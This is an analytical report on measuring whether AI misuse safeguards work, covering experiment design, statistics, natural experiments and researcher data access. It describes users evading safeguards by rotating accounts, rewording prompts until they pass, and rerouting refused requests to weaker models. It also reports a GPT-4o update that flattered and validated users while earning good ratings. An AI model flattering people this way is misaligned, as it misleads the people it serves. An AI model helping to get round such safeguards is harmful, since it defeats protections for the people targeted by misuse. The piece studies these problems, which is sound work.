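Later misuse means misuse by the same person, but a company's logs record accounts. Anthropic banned one operator who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake political news in Bangladesh. If a company randomly assigned each of those accounts to one of two classifier versions with equal odds, the chance of all 29 getting the same version would be about 1 in 270 million. After a block, such a person can continue from an account with the other version.

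Suppose that 100 people do this, moving from an account in the strict group to an unused one in the lenient group. If each group had 4,000 misusers beforehand, the company would now count 3,900 in the strict group and 4,100 in the lenient group. The total would still be 8,000, but the strict version would seem to have prevented 200 cases of misuse.

A company can reduce this problem by linking accounts that share payment details, devices or network addresses, and assigning each linked set to one version. It should use only links it knew about before the experiment. If investigators look for links mainly after a flag, the stricter version will lead to more investigations and therefore more links, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

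Serious offenders work hard to keep their accounts from being linked. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers for training its own models. The accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections routed through ordinary homes.

Many people can also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer, and blended the traffic with that of the keys' owners. An analyst relying on the logs would attribute the hacktivist's later misuse to the innocent owners.

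### People who leave look reformed

Someone who leaves the service after a block commits no further violations there. To measure misuse on its own service, the company should keep such users in the data and record zero violations for them after they leave. When it studies whether the block changed their behaviour, it should treat their outcome as missing, because it can't see what they do elsewhere.

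Suppose 10,000 users in each group sent a disputed request, and 500 in the strict group and 800 in the lenient group later misused the service. The strict group's block prevented 300 people from misusing this service. But if those 300 did the same thing with a competitor's model, the block prevented no misuse overall.

The block may have influenced who stayed, so dropping everyone who left doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,500 users have left the strict group by February and 1,000 the lenient group. Economists often deal with this using *Lee bounds*, which give a range for the effect on people who would have stayed whichever group they were in. The method assumes that the strict version makes some people leave but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left.

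The lenient group then still contains about 500 people whom the strict version would have driven away. Nobody knows which 500 they are, so the researcher considers both extremes:

- If all 500 are misusers, removing them leaves 300 misusers among 8,500 people, or 3.5%.
- If none are misusers, removing them leaves 800 among 8,500, or 9.4%.

In the strict group, 500 of the 8,500 people who stayed were misusers, or 5.9%. For people who would have stayed in either group, the effect of the block on the misuse rate therefore lies between −3.5 and +2.4 percentage points, before allowing for chance. The whole apparent benefit could come from misusers leaving. If the groups had lost equal numbers, the range would have shrunk to a single value, so keeping departures rare helps. Even then, the calculation would not measure what the people who left did elsewhere.

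### Evidence that misuse moves elsewhere

Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe offenders who came back after a ban or moved to other models. In October 2024, OpenAI first exposed "Stop News", the Russian influence operation that wrote video prompts apparently meant for other models. A year later it reported banning new accounts working for the same operation, which now generated far fewer images with ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that large scam centres usually try to restart after a ban and change some of their habits to avoid detection. A Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether it went ahead.

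Companies that share information sometimes discover that an actor has moved from one company's models to another's. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders.

In Anthropic's clearest case, a platform gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The developers then added a test that failed if a prohibited biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. This rerouting would look like success in Anthropic's logs, because the platform's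 users would send Claude fewer requests that trigger Anthropic's classifiers.

Offenders also move between models from the same company. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much less capable than Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping the work off those models, and judged that the help the researcher got was mainly clerical. A yes-or-no measure of later misuse would show no improvement here, even though the classifiers probably made the misuse less dangerous.

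None of these cases shows how often blocked users move elsewhere. Investigators recognise a returning user only if they link the old and new accounts. A company might publish the same five stories whether 100 or 900 of 1,000 banned users returned. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse.

Percentages in such reports can mislead in the same way. *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) covers an analysis of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The 67% is 560 of those 832 accounts, but Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone.

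### Where Reddit users went after a ban

A study of Reddit comes closer to measuring displacement because it follows everyone who commented in certain forums, including people who caused no further trouble. On 29 June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content but did not suspend their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, identified 112 of the larger forums and about 189,000 people who had commented in them earlier that year. They compared how these people's comments elsewhere on Reddit changed after the ban with how other users' comments changed over the same period.

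Users of the banned forums later used about 20% fewer slurs per comment elsewhere on Reddit. Most of the drop remained when the researchers compared comments within the same discussion, so these users had not merely moved to politer forums. The researchers applied the same dictionary of slurs to everybody, which avoids the unequal detection described above, but the dictionary would miss newly invented insults.

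After the ban, users of the banned forums were no more likely than others to stop commenting on Reddit. The most committed users commented more in other forums, by 10% according to the paper's introduction and about 5% according to its results section. The increase came from users of left-wing forums. The old communities did not appear to regroup. Users of banned forums replied to each other unusually often for only about a week, perhaps to discuss the ban.

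The ban may not have caused the whole drop in slurs. People who had spent little time in the banned forums cut back about as much as those who had spent most of their time there, although losing the forums would probably have affected the second group more. Reddit also imposed the ban during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and the protests may have changed how politically active users wrote. However, the researchers found no drop among users of similar forums that Reddit had left open.

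Di Lizia and Shevchenko could not follow people to other platforms. They point out that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, saw no significant rise in membership linked to the Reddit ban, but at least one banned forum did try to rebuild itself on a separate site. AI users may also be more likely than forum members to move elsewhere, because someone who wants working attack code can get it from any model that will write it, while a banned forum's regulars lose a particular group of people who are hard to replace.

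### How long a company can keep watching

A study of later misuse needs records that last at least as long as its follow-up. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when someone rewords a prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until a version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, a rule that took effect in June 2026. The rule applied to business customers who previously had "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic did not store their conversations.

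A 30-day retention period is too short for the worked example, in which the treatment lasts through January and the follow-up through February. The company could score each request as it arrives and keep only the verdict, but it could not rescore the requests later with a better classifier. Anthropic also keeps flagged material for longer than 30 days in some cases. A stricter classifier flags more, so more of its group's text would remain available for later review, and detection would again be unequal between groups.

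Some customers allow even less observation. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed its data retention policy within three months, after businesses objected. By then, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts or the model's answers. Such a system might support a study if it could store one verdict per user over several months.

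Users are hardest to track when they reach a model through another company's app. The AI provider may see only the app developer's account, with thousands of people's requests mixed together. OpenAI asks developers, but doesn't require them, to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for the person who sent the request. The identifier doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions, so the developer has to supply it each time. If a blocked person opens a new account in the app, only the developer can link it to the old one.

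OpenAI's sanctions can also end the observation. OpenAI may permanently block an identifier from its models, so no later misuse can appear under that identifier. If a developer's users repeatedly send high-risk requests, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation from GPT-5, usually after seven days. This removes harmless users from the data along with the offenders.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a million people use a service for a month and none of them uses it to carry out a serious attack. The true rate may still be above zero. If each person has a probability p of doing so, the chance of seeing no attacks among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the data:

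p ≈ 3 / n

If no attacks are observed among a million users, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack rate is about 3 per million. If the company would detect only 60% of attacks, the limit rises to about 5 per million. When no attacks are observed in either group, an experiment can't show whether the stricter safeguard prevents all attacks or none.

To compare two groups, a company needs enough cases in each. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users per group is roughly

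n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the misuse rates in the two groups. The table applies this to a safeguard that halves misuse and to one that lowers it by 7.5%, as in the worked example (from 0.40% to 0.37%).

| Misusers per million in the lenient group | Users needed per group if misuse halves | Users needed per group if misuse falls by 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 670,000 |
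| 100 | 470,000 | 27 million |
| 10 | 4.7 million | 270 million |
| 1 | 47 million | 2.7 billion |

The last figure would require 5.4 billion people across both groups, about two thirds of humanity. Shadow scoring reduces the number of users needed by identifying those whom the two versions treat differently, but it doesn't help when no cases occurred. The design therefore suits common kinds of misuse, such as scams and routine requests for malware, but cannot directly measure whether a safeguard prevents catastrophes.

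A company could instead study a more common warning sign, such as repeated requests about making a virus more transmissible. Even these may be too rare. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If 35 projects were split evenly between two classifier versions, and the stricter version doubled the share of projects abandoned from a fifth to two fifths, about four would stop in one group and seven in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

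Using a warning sign also requires assuming that people planning an attack respond to blocks the same way as the many others who send similar requests. A curious student may drop the subject after one refusal, while the virologists' platform, when blocked, sent its requests to another model.

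## Randomised tests of deployed models, their ethics and who can see the data

AI companies already randomly assign users to model versions, but their published tests measure whether users like a model rather than what they do afterwards. OpenAI has described one such test in unusual detail because it went wrong.

### How a test of GPT-4o missed the harm

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, OpenAI had given it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. These users seemed to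 like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Nothing in this account suggests that the random split failed, and people probably did prefer the new version. But someone encouraged in a rash decision may give the answer a thumbs-up, so ratings could not reveal the harm. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and it then judged the model partly by its ratings in the test. A model that had learned to please people instead of helping them would do well in both training and the test.

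To detect the harm, OpenAI would have had to keep each group on its version for several weeks and measure something other than approval, such as how many people became emotionally dependent on the model. It would also have needed large groups, because such dependence is rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a test would need about 16,000 users per group to detect a doubling of that share, and about 290,000 per group to detect a 20% relative increase.

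The release was too fast to serve as a second experiment. It began on a Thursday and reached everyone by Friday, which left nobody on the old version for comparison. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the earlier model. If the company had kept a random 1% of users on the old version, it could have compared them with everyone else, though only over a few days. OpenAI has since promised to improve its A/B tests and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when those tests look good.

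### A trial that followed people for four weeks

Longer follow-up is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran together. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

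With the same daily use, people in the voice groups ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group. The differences were small, with regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Conversations about personal topics left people a little lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but less dependent.

The trial can't show whether using a chatbot is good or bad for people, because all the participants used one. Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but holidays or the season could explain both. Participants chose how long to chat, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who chatted longest ended up lonelier and more dependent. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but some people may have chatted more because their month was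 going badly.

The randomly assigned mode also changed how long people chatted, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, comparing the modes "at equal daily use" removes that harm from the estimate. Researchers could not solve this by using the mode as an instrument for time spent, because hearing a voice might affect loneliness however long the chat lasts, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

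For a study of misuse, the trial is mainly useful as evidence that researchers and an AI company can assign people to versions at random, keep them there for a month and measure more than their satisfaction. But the participants volunteered for a study that an ethics board had approved, and researchers analysed the more than 300,000 messages they generated, so people who plan to write phishing emails are unlikely to sign up for a study like this.

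### Better answers are not the same as better outcomes

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced how often its responses in sensitive conversations fell short of the company's guidelines. OpenAI estimated that the reduction in real traffic was 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on AI.

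All of these figures count answers, and none shows what a person in crisis did after reading one.

Even as a measure of answers alone, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer undesired ones. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer, though they disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. The 89% figure probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Almost any new model would improve on questions chosen because the old one got them wrong. The estimates from real traffic don't have this flaw, but they compare one version with its predecessor, not two random groups of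 users.

OpenAI could have learned more by giving the update to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest. It already estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it could have compared that share between the halves. The result would still have been hard to interpret, because people may confide more in a model that responds well, in which case the better version would have more conversations about suicide. OpenAI would have needed an outcome from outside the chat, such as a survey some weeks later.

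### The nearest trials of 2026

No trial published in 2026 appears to have randomised a safeguard on an AI service and then measured users' later misuse. The closest is *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), in which the chatbot was the safeguard. The researchers recruited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and, after they consented, randomly assigned them to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group that did not.

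The researchers then measured how active the participants were on Reddit, how toxic their comments were, whether moderators removed anything they wrote in the following month and, in the second of two waves, whether they were suspended. None of these outcomes differed significantly from those of the control group. These are the right kind of outcomes, measured over a reasonable period, and the control group was not disadvantaged because Reddit's ordinary rules still applied to everyone. The result doesn't contradict the Facebook study, where deleting comments reduced later violations, because a friendly talk carries no penalty and people who agree to one about their own rudeness may differ from those who would refuse.

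*Safety Nudges*, the study that compared a week of hidden warnings with a week of visible ones, shows why it is risky to rely on people's reports of their own behaviour. Participants reported checking the chatbot's answers less often while the warnings were visible. But when the researchers later asked about chats without the tool, 26 said they now checked more than before the study, 17 said about the same and two said less. People may have used the chatbot for different things in the two weeks, or remembered their habits differently. A randomly chosen group without warnings would have settled whether the first explanation was right, and logs would have settled the second.

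### Who bears the risk

Testing a safeguard leaves some people less protected. In a drug trial those people are patients who agreed to take part, but in a trial of a misuse safeguard they are mostly outsiders, such as the targets of a scam, who did not consent and don't know that the experiment exists.

In the worked example with a million users on each version, the lenient group had 300 more misusers than the strict group. The experiment caused those 300 cases if the company would otherwise have given everyone the strict version, but prevented 300 cases if it would have given everyone the lenient one. The objection therefore depends on what the company would have done without the test, and it is strongest when a company weakens a safeguard that it already believes is effective.

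Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. How easily they could do so depends on the split. If half of all accounts get the lenient version, a person who opens five accounts has a 97% chance of getting it on at least one. If only 1% of accounts get it, somebody with 29 accounts, like the operator in Bangladesh whom Anthropic banned, has a 25% chance, but the smaller group also makes the estimate less precise. Keeping the experiment secret would help too, but it rules out asking for consent, and asking for consent would drive away the people the company wants to study.

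Releasing a change to everyone at once isn't safe either. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, and a slower, randomised release that measured the right outcomes would have exposed far fewer of them. A safeguard can also backfire, and a company that never tests it will not find out. These arguments justify randomising a change a company is about to make anyway, but not weakening a safeguard just to create a control group.

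### Designs that withhold less

A company can avoid most of the ethical problem by being selective about what it randomises, but each way of doing so narrows the question the experiment can answer.

The safest choice is to randomise only added strictness. Every account keeps at least the current safeguards, and a random tenth gets a stricter classifier. A person who opens dozens of accounts can then at best find the service that already existed. However, the stricter classifier will block more honest users by mistake. The experiment measures the effect of the additional blocks, but it can't show whether the existing safeguard works, because both groups have it. The uneven split also makes the estimate less precise. If the two million accounts in the worked example were divided 10 to 90 instead of evenly, the interval around −3 points would run from about −5.8 to −0.2 instead of from −4.7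 to −1.3.

A company could also randomise only borderline requests, which it would be content either to answer or to refuse. It would decide at random whether to answer each request that scores within a narrow band around the classifier's threshold, much as Fresh and Shin propose for disputed requests. Rephrasing spoils a comparison of people just above and just below the threshold, but randomising avoids this problem because both groups sent the same kinds of request. The company would have to keep each account's result fixed, or users could defeat the randomisation by resending a request, as they can with a load balancer. Only each person's first borderline request should count. The estimate would describe people who send borderline requests, who are mostly curious or unlucky. It would be of little use for understanding committed attackers, whose requests may score far above the band.

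Randomising only the wording of a notice withholds no protection, because the classifier still blocks every flagged request. The company randomly assigns each user to see a bare refusal, an explanation or a warning that further attempts could lead to suspension. Any difference in later misuse is then due to the wording, as long as the company enforces the same sanctions in every group. The experiment can't measure the effect of the block, but it could show whether people respond to a sanction or to being told about it, which the Facebook study left open. It also needs fairly few users. The strict group in the worked example has 15,000 blocked users, of whom 5.3% later misuse the service. Splitting them between two notices would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1 percentage point, or a fifth of their misuse.

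Finally, a company can randomise the order of release. If a new safeguard takes four weeks to reach everyone for technical reasons, randomising the order harms nobody, and the company can compare accounts that have the safeguard with those still waiting for it. Once everyone has it, the company can only compare accounts that have had it for longer with those that have had it for less time. That might show whether the effect grows or fades, but not how having the safeguard compares with having none. Slowing the release to get a longer comparison would again withhold protection from users.

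### What embedded evaluators can see

The company that deploys a model holds all the records such a study needs: which version each account was assigned, what each classifier decided and what the user did later. Until recently, outsiders could not examine these kinds of records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting independent evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to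 redact some sensitive findings.

The first major report shows how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He declined to give the committee the missing material because it could help other AI developers, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

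A study of later misuse should need fewer redactions. The estimate in the shadow-scored example depends on only twelve counts, which are the numbers of users and later misusers in each group for each of the three kinds of user. Those counts contain no conversations and are unlikely to help a competitor build a better model. An evaluator inside the company could check the random assignment, the definition of misuse and the counts against the logs, and then publish the table.

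OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their work covers the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the nonprofit's staff will see for six weeks from early December: a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, documents arguing that the models are safe, and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The list doesn't include users' conversations or account histories. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, so a refusal to share user records would at least be public.

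The worked example would also take longer than six weeks, since it needs a month of treatment and a month of follow-up. Evaluators could examine the records of a finished experiment but could not watch one from start to end.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the programme's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These limits matter for a natural experiment because the rules that actually determined who got which version may exist only in engineers' memories and chat threads. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in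 advance.

### Whether EU law opens ChatGPT's records

Researchers in Europe may soon have a legal way to get data without an invitation. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator in a company's home country (Ireland, for OpenAI) can require a very large platform or search engine to share data with vetted researchers, who must be studying systemic risks in the EU or how well the company reduces them. A study of whether a safeguard prevents misuse seems to fit the second purpose well.

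According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT was classified as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, although the Act did not name chatbots in this category. OpenAI reports about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The company has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties, which include access for vetted researchers, according to Search Engine Journal. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* puts the deadline in January 2027, so researchers could not yet rely on this right in early December 2026.

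It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe them as applying to the search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. A person who asks for working malware may never trigger a web search. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written before the decision, argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because people can hold long conversations with it and build custom applications. If regulators took that view, researchers would have a better case for seeing records of ordinary chats. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to fall under these rules, so the designation gave researchers no way to obtain Claude's logs.

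Even where Article 40 applies, a company can ask the regulator to change a request if answering it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. OpenAI could plausibly argue that detailed classifier verdicts would teach people how to evade the classifier. Researchers can also request only existing data, and can't make OpenAI assign users at random. Without random assignment, even complete logs would leave them comparing blocked users with unblocked ones. The most useful request might therefore be for data from the company's old A/B tests, including which version each account received and how it was used in the months after the test ended.

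## Misrouting, suspensions and staggered updates as natural experiments

A bug can send people to the wrong servers, a government order can remove a model overnight, and an update can reach one platform before another. Such events affect similar users differently without anyone planning an experiment. Anthropic has published dates and figures for four such events. Nobody appears to have used them to study later misuse. Of the four, only the biology classifier update of August 2026 changed a safeguard for some users before others.

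| Event | Whom it reached | Did a safeguard change? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, August to September 2025 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | No | It changed the quality of answers instead |
| Claude Code changes, March to April 2026 | Different groups of users at different times | No | They changed the quality of answers instead |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Everyone | Only on the model's return | Nobody kept the model |
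| Biology classifier update, August 2026 | Anthropic's own products first | Yes | Customers differ by platform |

### A routing error that stuck to people

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming version with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the users who sent them got worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing caused many more requests to be misrouted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix by 18 September.

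The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up messages usually went there too. That makes the error more useful to a researcher than ordinary load balancing, which gives every heavy user about the same mixture of servers.

But whether a user was ever affected depended on how many messages they sent as well as on chance. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 10 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one misrouting, and someone who sent 500 would have about a 99% chance. Comparing affected users with unaffected ones would therefore mostly compare heavy users with light users.

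A researcher could avoid this by looking only at where each person's first request after 29 August went, since everyone has exactly one. Suppose that 10% of these first requests went to the wrong servers. Because routing was sticky, the people who sent them might then have got 70% of their answers that week from the wrong servers, compared with 5% for everyone else. The first stage would be 65 percentage points, far larger than two classifier versions could produce.

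This works only if the first request's destination was close to random, which the company's engineers would have to confirm. The comparison would also have to be within the same hour and platform, because the error rate changed a lot over time and differed between platforms. At its peak the error affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

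Two more bugs, both on Google's TPU chips, complicate the comparison. From 25 August, one put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely next word from a model's options. If the long-context servers used a different mix of chips from the ordinary servers, their users would have met these bugs at a different rate, and the comparison would measure the combined effect of several faults.

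Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the misrouting changed which requests the service blocked, so the episode can't show how blocks affect later misuse. The episode might help separate the effects of a fallback's two parts, the notice and the weaker answer, because people got worse answers with no notice. If many would-be misusers left afterward, weaker answers alone might explain part of a fallback's effect.

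The precision would be modest. With a million users, 10% of them misrouted, and a misuse rate of 0.4%, the 95% interval would extend about 0.04 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to detect bad answers driving away a fifth of misusers, but not the direct effect of 0.02 points that distorted the earlier worked example.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes. Each had affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and none reached customers using the API directly. The changes did not alter any safeguard, but some would make better natural experiments than others.

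On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering in Claude Code from high to medium. Most users kept the new default, but it applied to everyone at once and the users who overrode it chose to, which left no randomly assigned comparison group. The best evidence would come from Anthropic's reversal of the change on 7 April. If the lower setting affected people's behaviour, the effect should appear in early March and fade after 7 April, a pattern few unrelated trends would follow.

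To save time and cost, the change of 26 March made the software delete Claude's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Until the fix on 10 April, someone who came back after 61 minutes could therefore get a much worse assistant than someone who came back after 59.

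The one-hour inactivity limit suits a regression discontinuity better than a classifier's threshold does. Blocked users can get under a threshold by rewording, but users who don't know about the time limit won't shorten their breaks to stay under it. The service also discards its stored copy of a conversation after a period of inactivity, and the next message then uses up more of the user's allowance. If that happens at about the one-hour mark, two things change there at once. A researcher could measure the gap at one hour in early March, when only the stored copy was affected, and subtract it from the gap in April.

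On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Opus 4.7 was released the same day as the instruction, so its users have no earlier period for comparison. Users of the older Opus 4.6 got the instruction without a change of model, but some presumably switched to Opus 4.7 that week, and those who stayed may not be typical.

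Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. If it also randomised the order in which users received each change, those still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report.

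The timing of the suspension was unrelated to what ordinary users were doing, which helps a natural experiment. The order as written would also have created a comparison group, because Americans would have kept the model while foreigners lost it. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. That left no group with continued access to show what Fable users would have done without the suspension.

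Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the company could still ask whether people who had been misusing Fable moved to Opus. It could compare the change in flagged Opus requests among recent Fable users with the change among people who had never tried Fable. Several features of the episode would make the answer hard to trust:

- Fable had been out for little more than three days. People who try a new model in its first three days are unusual, and there is almost no record of how they normally used it.
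- The first two days without Fable were a weekend, when people use such tools differently, and Fable had never been through a weekend that could serve as a comparison.
- The safeguards were already changing. On 11 June, as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, noted, Anthropic said it would make Fable's hidden safeguard visible.
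- A business whose data Anthropic kept only because of Fable's 30-day retention rule would have become harder to observe just as it moved to an older model.

Comparing misuse before the suspension with misuse after Fable's return on 1 July would be even worse. Fable came back with a stricter hacking classifier, but other changes could also have raised or lowered misuse in July. Anthropic announced that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July and would then have to pay by usage. Somebody who needs hundreds of attempts to get past a classifier has a reason to stop once each attempt costs money. News reports had also made it widely known that there was a way round the safeguards, which may have attracted people who wanted to find it.

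Mythos 5 returned in stages, with a set of US organisations regaining access after the government approved it on 26 June. But the government and Anthropic had chosen these organisations because they trusted them, so this group can't be fairly compared with those still waiting.

### Difference-in-differences and the biology update

On 6 August 2026, Anthropic switched Fable 5 to the retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The change took effect on Claude's apps and on the Claude Platform, where developers use Anthropic's API. Anthropic's help page lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and the Claude Platform on AWS as "to follow", so for some time people asking the same question could get the old classifier on one platform and the new one on another.

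Researchers usually analyse such an event with *difference-in-differences*. They measure how the outcome changed in the group that got the update and subtract how it changed in the group that did not:

effect = (updated group after − updated group before) − (other group after − other group before)

Suppose that the cloud platforms kept the old classifier throughout August, and that these shares of accounts misused Fable 5 (the figures are invented):

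| | July | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own products | 0.40% | 0.43% | +0.03 points |
| Cloud platforms | 0.20% | 0.22% | +0.02 points |
| Difference | 0.20 points | 0.21 points | **+0.01 points** |

Misuse was already twice as common on Anthropic's own products in July, so comparing the two groups in August alone would wrongly suggest that the looser classifier had doubled it. Misuse also rose where nothing had changed, so looking only at the rise of 0.03 percentage points on Anthropic's own products would overstate the classifier's effect. Difference-in-differences removes both the lasting gap between the platforms and whatever affected all of them in August, leaving a rise of 0.01 percentage points, or 100 misusers per million accounts.

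The method depends on the *parallel-trends* assumption that, without the update, misuse on Anthropic's own products would have changed by as much as it did on the cloud platforms. This assumption can hold even if the groups have different levels of misuse, as they do here.

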